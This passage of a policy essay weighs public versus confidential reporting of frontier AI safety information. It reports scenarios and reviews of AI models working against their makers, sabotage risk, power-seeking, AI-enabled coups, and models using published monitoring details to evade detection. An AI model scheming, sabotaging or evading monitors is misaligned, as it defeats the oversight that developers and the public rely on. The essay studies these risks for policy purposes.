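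Supporters of publication can answer that a company that announced it was doing nothing would at least alert customers and legislators. That may be enough to shame a company that cares about its reputation, but not one willing to endure criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to add independent verification, minimum standards, and emergency powers for officials who learn of an imminent catastrophe. The group would also let an agency change which incidents companies must report, but it did not ask for the reports to be public.

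## The case for reporting to government in confidence

Supporters of confidential filing mostly accept that companies should publish something. They want a government agency to receive the rest, including test results that would help attackers, details of a company's security, and reports of unfixed flaws.

### What companies would file

Many developers have already accepted the principle of reporting to government in confidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised to publish how they manage severe risks, unless publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, they "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments.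 The commitments are voluntary, and the text adds "as appropriate", so each company decides how much to tell its government.

Three papers are more specific. Kolt and colleagues published theirs a month before the summit. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors worked, so the paper partly shows what people inside a large developer thought workable. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) applies the Seoul promise to the months before a company trains a model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tests for dangerous capabilities.

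| | What companies would file | Who would receive it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Current and planned training runs; test results; incidents and near misses; safeguards | Government; other developers that also report, and independent experts, would see everything except the training details | Secure channels; no company names in some reports to other developers and experts; limits on legal liability |
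| Belfield | Training dates, computing power, data, expected capabilities, location of the computers, security measures | The public, or the home government alone where publishing would do too much harm | Only a general statement about security would be public |
| Bowen and colleagues | Full methods and results of tests with and without safeguards; access to the model without safeguards | Government AI safety institutes | Confidentiality agreements and strict security rules |

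Kolt and colleagues use "near misses" to mean events that could have caused harm but didn't. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of them. Kolt and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies from legal liability arising from what they report, combined with penalties for false reports. They fear that without a safe harbour, a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously. But a broad safe harbour could make it harder for people harmed by a model to sue.

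OpenAI has proposed a federal testing body as the main recipient of confidential reports. In August 2025 it asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to PYMNTS. It had in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. CAISI has no legal power over developers, so the proposal would have let a company replace a legal duty with a voluntary agreement.

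OpenAI has since asked for tougher rules. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a summary saying CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models. In September 2026 the company called for mandatory national rules and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. It says it prefers a federal body because testing the most advanced systems takes "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate".

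### Why an agency

Some information helps attackers more than it helps the public. For example, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers list any software they use that has known vulnerabilities, and explain why they still use it. Hackers could use a published list to decide where to start, while a cybersecurity agency that received it in confidence could tell the company which flaws to fix first. Similarly, Belfield suggests that a company say publicly only whether its security meets its commitments, and tell its government its level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

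An agency that receives the same information from every developer can also compare developers. Belfield points out that a model's training time, computing power, data and expected capabilities should roughly match, because models trained with more computing power and data tend to be more capable. If a company forecast a modest model but planned an enormous training run, officials could ask why. Outsiders could make the same check if companies published the figures, and Belfield thinks publishing them would bring substantial benefits. But companies may resist, since competitors could use the figures to estimate a company's costs and release dates.

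Officials can warn potential victims before a flaw becomes widely known. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into software used by hundreds of hospitals. Publishing the details would expose every hospital that hadn't fixed the software, and the developer probably doesn't know which hospitals use it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a federal plan for a centre where banks, utilities and other providers of essential services would report AI-enabled attacks and vulnerabilities. The centre would then alert the others.

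Companies can do some of this without government. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This can protect the companies' models, but it does little for non-members such as hospitals.

An agency can also act on the day it receives a report, even if the facts are still uncertain. OES, California's disaster agency, also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, so it knows whom to call. Belfield argues that governments could prepare police and cybersecurity responses to a new model if companies told them about it before training began. But SB 53 gives companies 15 days to file most reports, which weakens this advantage, and OES can't order a company to withdraw a model. It can warn people and organise help, which is valuable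 in an emergency but doesn't remove the cause.

Finally, officials answer to voters, while a company's managers answer to its owners. If an agency ignores a warning and people die, voters can remove the governor who appointed its head. But they can only hold the governor responsible if they find out that the agency received the warning, and confidentiality makes that less likely. The argument is also weaker across borders. The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so a French hospital attacked with an American model would depend on officials whom French voters can't remove.

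Supporters often add that companies will report more if their reports stay private. If so, the case for confidential reporting is much stronger, but the other arguments don't depend on this claim.

### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

Bowen and colleagues are the most precise about which facts should go to the public and which to an agency. They want companies to test each model twice. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a version that refuses no requests, to estimate what someone could do after defeating the model's safeguards or stealing its weights. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the version that customers use, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and may also have filters. Testers can't discover every trick, so the second result is a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

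A company can mislead its readers if it reports only how often its model refuses dangerous requests, or only what the model is capable of. Two models might both refuse nearly every request for help with a chemical weapon, though one knows little chemistry and the other could guide a novice through the work. Customers would see the same refusals from both, but a thief who stole the second could do far more harm. The second model's developer would need to spend much more on protecting the weights, and shouldn't let anyone download it.

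Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports on their models, mostly from 2024, and found that only OpenAI had given detailed results both with and without safeguards, in its report on o1. Google described tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on and said that refusals had become more frequent, but not how frequent. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude and reported whether it had crossed certain thresholds, but not how often it refused or how well the finished model's safeguards worked. Meta said in one sentence that it had found that Llama 3.1 gave malicious users no meaningful help, without saying which version it had tested. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model. Companies may have improved since then, but newer models make any remaining gaps more serious.

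The researchers also ran an experiment to show why both results matter. They had no models without safeguards, so they tested four models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% for knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. If 60% is too high a score for a model without safeguards, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before release, whereas o1 mainly needed protection against theft and tampering. With only 39 requests and a rough measure of knowledge, the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the models, and the researchers don't claim more for it.

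Under their proposal, a company would tell the public whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It would give the exact scores and methods to a government institute, which would write a public summary for the company to include in its documents. The institute would also receive the model without safeguards so it could check the company's results. Bowen and colleagues would keep the scores private because a table showing which model knows the most about chemical weapons and refuses the fewest requests would help an attacker choose a model. Saying only whether a model crossed the threshold reveals much less, as in the earlier example of a weapons test.

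The statement is also easy to game, because a company that chooses its own threshold can set it high. The public would therefore depend on the institute's summary to learn whether a company that reported "not crossed" had come close to crossing.

This part of the plan is in trouble in the United States, where the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials that month about reports of the order (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A company could now give CAISI everything Bowen and colleagues ask for, and the public might still get no summary.

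### Whether the agencies can use what they receive

The most obvious objection is that a filing is useless if nobody at the agency can understand it. Kolt and colleagues accept this, and say a recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. They say governments will have to develop this new capacity, which will take significant time and talent.

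OES has very little capacity for AI work. For the year beginning in July 2026, the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 to set up the channels for reporting incidents and filing summaries of internal-use risks, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office had 1,914 positions in the proposed budget. The governor also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to implement SB 53. The committee's staff recommended leaving both proposals open in March, so the final figures may differ. Two people can log reports and call the right emergency service, but they could hardly judge whether a developer's reasoning about a deceptive model is sound.

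Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research on OpenAI's models. But its 2026 budget is only about $15 million, and no developer or federal agency has to follow its advice. Its independence is also doubtful. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer.

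The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but did so before the release of two models that the institute considers markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors legislation on CAISI, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

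Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of what a better-funded agency can do. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, Transformer reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Like CAISI, the institute has no regulatory powers, so a capable agency can improve a model's safety without them if companies give it access. The evidence is less clear about what would happen if a company refused.

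Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself and require access to the source code if necessary. Bowen and colleagues cite this power as a precedent for the access they want. The office will need enough specialists both to use Article 92 and to read the full report on each model that it receives from developers who sign the Code of Practice.

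Supporters can fairly reply that legislators can fix a staffing problem, and that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. But the government needs to hire the experts before it relies on the filings. If nobody reads a warning, the public may be worse off than if the company had never filed it, because people will assume that someone has checked.

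## The case against letting the state alone know

Even if an agency has the experts to understand a company's filing and act on it, nobody else in public life can object to what officials do next without knowing what the filing contained. Holders of the third view worry most about this with transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as industrialisation did. They accept that officials should know about such a system, but think others outside the company should know too.

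Most of the arguments come from two small research groups, Forethought and the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2024 TIME proposal on transparency, leads the AI Futures Project. Both groups rely more on scenarios and reasoning than on data, because the events they write about haven't happened.

### From a filing to a decision

A company might test a new model and find that it can do most AI research by itself. The company could then run thousands of copies to design the next model, which might be even better at research.

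The model is for internal use only, so California doesn't require a transparency report. The finding would most naturally appear in the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which reaches the state only as a confidential summary to OES. The summary might not mention the finding, because skill at research isn't itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The company would have to think that this skill made a catastrophic risk, such as losing control of the model, more likely.

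OES has no say over national strategy, so the finding would also have to reach Washington. A federal rule like the one that lapsed in 2025 could require the company to report it there, or the company could brief the White House itself. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, the fictional developer OpenBrain decides not to release a model called Agent-2 and shows it to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the federal AI safety institute. OpenBrain briefs them partly because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them". Apart from the company's people and Chinese spies, only a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do.

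Those officials could help the company build the next model before a rival country does. Researchers who doubt that the model is safe would object if they knew. The officials could instead restrict who may use the model, and the people they shut out would want to see the reasons. If they funded the developer, rival companies and the legislators who approve the budget would have questions. If they took over the company, nearly everyone would be interested, especially the shareholders. Any of these choices might be right, but the officials would hear objections only from people who already had the information.

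In the scenario, the Defense Department sees an advantage in cyberwarfare. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president, on the advice of technology executives, settles for stricter security. Months later the White House draws up plans to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain if the country's lead is threatened. Britain's AI institute doesn't find out about OpenBrain's unreleased models, because the company had promised to share models before "deployment" and defined that as external release.

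The public learns in July 2027, five months after the first briefing, that OpenBrain claims to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work. It learns of the company's most advanced model, Agent-4, only in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the model may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, but a joint committee of company and government representatives decides whether to stop using Agent-4. The committee is told that a Chinese rival is two months behind. By this time Agent-2, the model that officials discussed in February, is long out of date.

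A delay that would be tolerable for most state secrets could matter here, because if AI speeds up AI research, a few months of secrecy may span several generations of models. The story illustrates this risk, but it can't show that real officials would behave as its characters do, and its median forecast for superhuman coding systems moved back by a year and a half in July 2025.

### Mistakes and seizures of power

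The first danger is an honest mistake. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and expects the gap to grow. During that time, he predicts, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each could leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system that pursues the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it is safe.

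He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The range is so wide that the estimate is a guess, and a thousand amateurs might add less than ten specialists would. Still, a small group that has already approved a system has a motive to believe it is safe, and adding more specialists who answer to the same leaders wouldn't remove that motive.

Kokotajlo also thinks that telling only the president could make things worse than telling nobody in government. A president who first heard of a dangerous secret project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company had already briefed the president and argued convincingly that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands, the president might treat the whistleblower as a traitor. So confidential reporting could make it harder for employees to raise the alarm, although that depends on the president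 and on how well the law protects whistleblowers.

The second danger is that someone abuses the secret. Anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems able to do these people's work would remove that check. The paper identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to exploit them.

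Secrecy helps with all three, because legislators and judges can't guard against a capability they have never heard of. But a filing only describes a model, so an official who learns from it that the model can plan a cyberattack still needs the company's help, or control of the company, to use it. The coup argument is therefore much stronger when the state runs or closely directs an AI project than when an agency receives confidential quarterly summaries. Reporting could still lead to state control, because officials have to learn that a model is worth controlling before they try to control it.

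Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western governments merge AGI development into a single project. Without rival developers, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The project and the American government would also grow closer, since a president can work closely with only so many companies. The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. However, a single project might race less recklessly than several and protect its models better from theft.

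If progress is very fast, the stakes could be higher still. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world, and others regain power only if the project chooses to give it back. The essay calls this speculative, and slower progress would give outsiders more time to notice and respond.

### Who else should know

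Kokotajlo's essay is the most specific about who should be told. Under its proposal, a company whose models passed agreed scores would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to models it was still using internally. The company would also publish a safety case and let its employees criticise it online without asking permission, but it would not publish the model's weights. Kokotajlo concedes that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

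Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar put more weight on spreading information and access among institutions that can check each other. They want developers to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to give several independent parties access to powerful capabilities. They also want legislatures to have enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects. Some of the information could go to a legislative committee or an independent body without being made public.

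Forethought's note on a single project proposes making information about the project's capabilities and risk analyses widely available and limiting the project's legal powers. It warns that these safeguards would depend on policy, which a powerful enough project could abandon, whereas rival companies have to compete to survive. Forethought's later essay, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies, including the United States. Several governments would then presumably know what the project was doing, though their citizens might not.

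SB 53's rules on internal use would not satisfy any of these proposals. The computing-power disclosure that the Governor's November report recommends would come closer if the figure were public.

### The atomic precedent

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual comparison. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Kokotajlo argues that its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. They briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, but most members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. As a senator investigating waste in military spending, Harry Truman dropped his questions about one of the plants at the Secretary of War's request. He received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, almost two weeks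 after he became president.

The Manhattan Project kept the design of the atomic bomb and the methods for producing its fuel secret, and there were good reasons to keep both from Germany and Japan. But the Soviet Union had spies inside the project and learned them anyway. Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did.

Secrecy also prevented any public debate about whether and how to use the bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking the president not to use it on Japan unless he had first published his surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels and apparently never reached him. An open debate might not have changed the outcome, since 85% of Americans approved of the bombing in a Gallup poll that August, though Gallup conducted the poll after two cities had been destroyed.

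After the war, Congress made the secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers later called this information "born secret", because it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

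Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing about the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly settled terms for cooperating on the bomb, including that neither country would use it against third parties without the other's consent. The Act cut off most of that cooperation. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have acted differently if he had seen the agreement. If so, the secrecy led to a worse law by the sponsor's own standards.

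The decision on the hydrogen bomb is closest to the imagined AI filing. In a secret report in October 1949, the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the bomb. The public learned of the question only because a senator mentioned it on television, and in January 1950 Truman announced that work would go ahead. People outside government couldn't read the advisers' reasons for more than 20 years.

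The Act did, however, set up a congressional committee that the Commission had to keep informed. SB 53 has no comparable arrangement for internal-use summaries. But California's law is much milder in that a company remains free to publish its own filing. A "born secret" rule for AI would take that freedom away, so a company that wanted to warn the public would need the government's permission.

### An order in June 2026

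The American government has already made at least one major decision about an AI model on evidence that the public couldn't examine at the time. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

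According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a further passage in which the company described "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a report of the technique and said that other public models could do the same.

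IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) traces the order to calls to Washington about something Amazon had found. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter followed directly. A source familiar with Anthropic told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic or people close to it. Officials may have had better reasons than the company suggests, but outsiders had no way to tell. If the weakness was serious, publishing the exact technique would have been reckless, but the government could have said what kind of harm it feared and why other models didn't pose the same risk. The evidence apparently came from another company, so the case doesn't show what officials do with confidential filings.

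The Fable 5 case shows how much public scrutiny of a government order depends on whether the model is already on sale. Willison was running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop working, and he lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived. Customers, journalists and lawyers could start arguing about the order that evening. If the government gave a similar order about a model used only inside a company, there would be no customers to notice.

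### Secrecy and the race

The case for secrecy is stronger than these examples suggest, because some state secrets are worth keeping. Few people think a government should publish the design of a warhead or warn a criminal gang that the police are watching it. An official who learns that a model can hack into power stations needs time to get them fixed, and foreign negotiators may speak more freely in private.

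Publication could also start a race. If a company announced that its model could do most AI research, rivals would learn that the goal was within reach and might spend more and test less. Governments might do the same. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying whether or not the American public is told.

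His first point is hard to test. Investors and politicians could probably find even more money if they were sure that a rival had succeeded. The second covers only China and depends on how good its spies are. A smaller country or a company without an intelligence service might learn a great deal from the announcement.

Forethought's note on a single project contains a better argument for secrecy. A country with a larger lead is under less pressure to race and can spend more time on safety before anyone catches up, so secrecy could help if it preserved the lead. But the country's leaders would have to use the extra time to slow down, and the public couldn't press them to do so if it didn't know they had it.

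Much of this conflict disappears if companies announce a new capability without explaining how they achieved it, as Kokotajlo and Ball proposed. The War Department took a similar approach in August 1945 with the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how the bomb was made but left out the details of its construction. The report came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, too late to inform the decision to use the bomb. With AI, officials could disclose a capability within weeks and keep training methods, weights and unfixed vulnerabilities secret for as long as necessary. Rivals would still gain something from the announcement, and nobody knows how much. But a legislature can't debate whether to race rivals, or whether to restrict, fund or take over a developer, until it knows about the capability that raises those questions.

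## How much safety information is unfit to publish

Officials can usually publish part of a safety document and withhold the rest, just as they can announce a capability without explaining how a company achieved it. Most of these documents mix material that would help an attacker or a competitor with material that wouldn't, so a law that keeps a whole document secret because of one paragraph withholds much more than it needs to.

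### What an attacker would learn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard is information whose details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is enough to cause harm without the details. An attention hazard is information that is already available but becomes more dangerous when someone points to it.

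Bostrom's list of information hazards is much longer than this and includes the harm to a firm whose competitors get its intellectual property, and the embarrassment of people whose failings come out. He didn't claim that every hazard justifies secrecy. So when a company calls something an information hazard, it could mean that a terrorist would find it useful or only that customers would find it alarming. A better test for a safety law is what the item would enable a malicious reader to do that they couldn't do before.

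| Item | What a malicious reader would gain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a model crossed a danger threshold | A hint about which model to trick or steal | Everyone |
| How often a released model refuses dangerous requests | Little, because anyone with an account can test this | Everyone |
| Exact scores without safeguards | A ranking of which models are most worth stealing | An agency and independent testers |
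| Who took part in a test, for how long and with what tools | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| Elicitation prompts, which testers use to get the most out of a model | A shortcut to the same results | An agency and independent testers |
| Weapons questions and the model's answers | Some of the instructions | As few people as possible |
| An unpatched flaw | A way in that works today | Whoever can fix it, then everyone |
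| Security measures in general terms | Little | Everyone |
| Monitoring rules and known gaps in security | A guide to what to avoid | An agency or auditors |

This sorting is a judgement, and Bowen and colleagues would be stricter about publishing scores, including refusal rates. Their caution has become more reasonable in one respect. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as past its threshold for help with known weapons. An attacker would need the scores to choose between those models, though the public also needs them to compare the models.

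The case for publishing an outline of the method is stronger. MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test of help with novel weapons that it knew of was from May, and urged Anthropic to develop new ones with third parties. MCNAIR could make this criticism because Anthropic had publicly described its tests.

Some safety information is dangerous to publish only until the flaw it describes is fixed. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to the unfiltered models. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors before April 2026. Publishing this in March would have shown attackers a way to get access. Anthropic published it in August, after closing the gap, when it was useful mainly to other companies that might have made the same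 mistake. A law could therefore set a date for publishing a flaw instead of exempting it from disclosure forever.

The malicious reader might also be an AI model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) warns that details of a company's safeguards could help misaligned models evade them. Models train on text from the internet, so a public account of how a company monitors its models could teach later models how to avoid detection. METR ends some of its reviews with a "canary", a unique string of characters that helps developers find a document and keep it out of their training data. But keeping text out is difficult. An internal review that Anthropic published in August found that one of the company's mechanisms for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into training.

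### Redaction in practice

Anthropic says it redacts its 2026 risk reports to remove text that would increase the risk of misuse and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires Anthropic to weigh its own commercial interests against the public's, and an outsider might weigh them differently.

METR reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions the model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed whether the stated reasons for the redactions were accurate, whether each redaction struck a fair balance, and whether the redacted text mattered to any of its disagreements with Anthropic.

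METR largely supported Anthropic's five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction was partly about the company's own operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little downside.

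METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic's check before publication led METR to reword one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future. The veto power doesn't seem to have kept METR from being critical, since the review faults Anthropic's reasoning in several places.

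Information that was never in Anthropic's report mattered more than the redactions. METR dropped or softened several criticisms after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, METR had worried that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power, but it downgraded the problem from "significant" to "minor" after Anthropic shared more results from its scan of those tasks. Anthropic also told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that an experiment on the model's ability to do suspicious things unnoticed had methodological problems. Readers know about these two problems because METR published them, though METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such details in its report.

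A second METR review found a more serious version of the same problem. The section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research had no marked redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and called the report's own evidence inadequate.

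A rule about redactions covers only information that a company has written down and then removed. SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify redactions, but a company that writes a summary with little detail has no redactions to justify. This is another reason for a law to require specific facts.

Even a marked redaction can be hard to judge. Anthropic's August risk report redacted one incident completely. The company had asked a copy of its Mythos 5 model, with access to internal messages and documents, to check the draft. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but didn't restore the incident. A company's own model is hardly independent, and the trust that can order an outside review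 of the report hadn't done so when the report came out.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was grateful for Anthropic's 186-page document and thought it revealed a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. But he said his favourable view assumed that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers have no way to check.

Redactions also affect what outside testers publish about other companies. Sato, of METR, listed what METR had cut from one of its reports after OpenAI's review, including some longer extracts from a model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He said the cuts didn't change METR's conclusions. Developers keep such reasoning private partly because competitors can train their own models on it, so the reasoning is closer to a trade secret than to a danger.

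### Trade secrets in the government's hands

Model training methods can easily qualify as trade secrets, because a competitor would pay for them. Few competitors would pay to learn that a model failed a safety test. But American law often protects business information even when it would be of little help to a competitor, and the protection depends partly on what the government promised when it collected the information.

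The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides, and objected when the law allowed the agency to publish the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so publishing such data from those years would be a taking. From 1978, the law made clear that the agency could publish health and safety data. Monsanto submitted its data anyway, in return for permission to sell its products, and could not reasonably have expected secrecy.

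Congress's 1978 rule is a useful model for AI. It let the public see the methods and results of safety tests, even when these were trade secrets, but generally protected manufacturing processes. An AI law could similarly make safety tests public and protect training methods.

The *Monsanto* decision also suggests that a legislature should decide what to publish before it collects anything. If California later published the confidential summaries it already holds, a developer could argue that the state had broken a promise. The state would be safer if it changed the rule only for future filings.

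However, a pesticide company gets a licence in return for its data, while AI developers get none under SB 53. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court treated a similar difference as important. It struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. The court considered this a taking of trade secrets, even though the law had warned companies about publication. A state that required AI companies to reveal their training recipes could lose in the same way. A requirement to publish test results would be much easier to defend, because test results are rarely as valuable as a recipe.

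For information held by federal agencies, the main question is what counts as confidential under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request agency documents, including those that companies give CAISI. The Act exempts confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts held that this usually meant information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), after a newspaper sought to learn how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy.

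AI safety information is easy to keep secret once a federal agency has promised to do so, because a company that never publishes its test results can point to that practice as evidence that they are confidential. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act may limit this secrecy by requiring agencies to reasonably expect harm from disclosure before they refuse a request, but courts have disagreed about what the amendment requires for commercial information.

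Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. No comparable penalty applies to an official who withholds too much, so a cautious official will keep a test result secret when it is unclear whether it is commercially sensitive. The Act doesn't apply to state employees. Congress could remove the problem by listing the safety facts that an agency may publish.

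### Crash reports with the story removed

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems. It publishes the data but has let companies claim confidentiality, as business information, for the system's version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. NHTSA itself receives the full report.

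When the agency first published the data, in June 2022, carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla routinely claimed that its crash narratives were confidential, including those from the robotaxi service it started in Austin, Texas. By January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes there and withheld all 14 narratives, according to a count by the news site Electrek. Waymo, a competitor with many more driverless cars on the road, let the agency publish its narratives.

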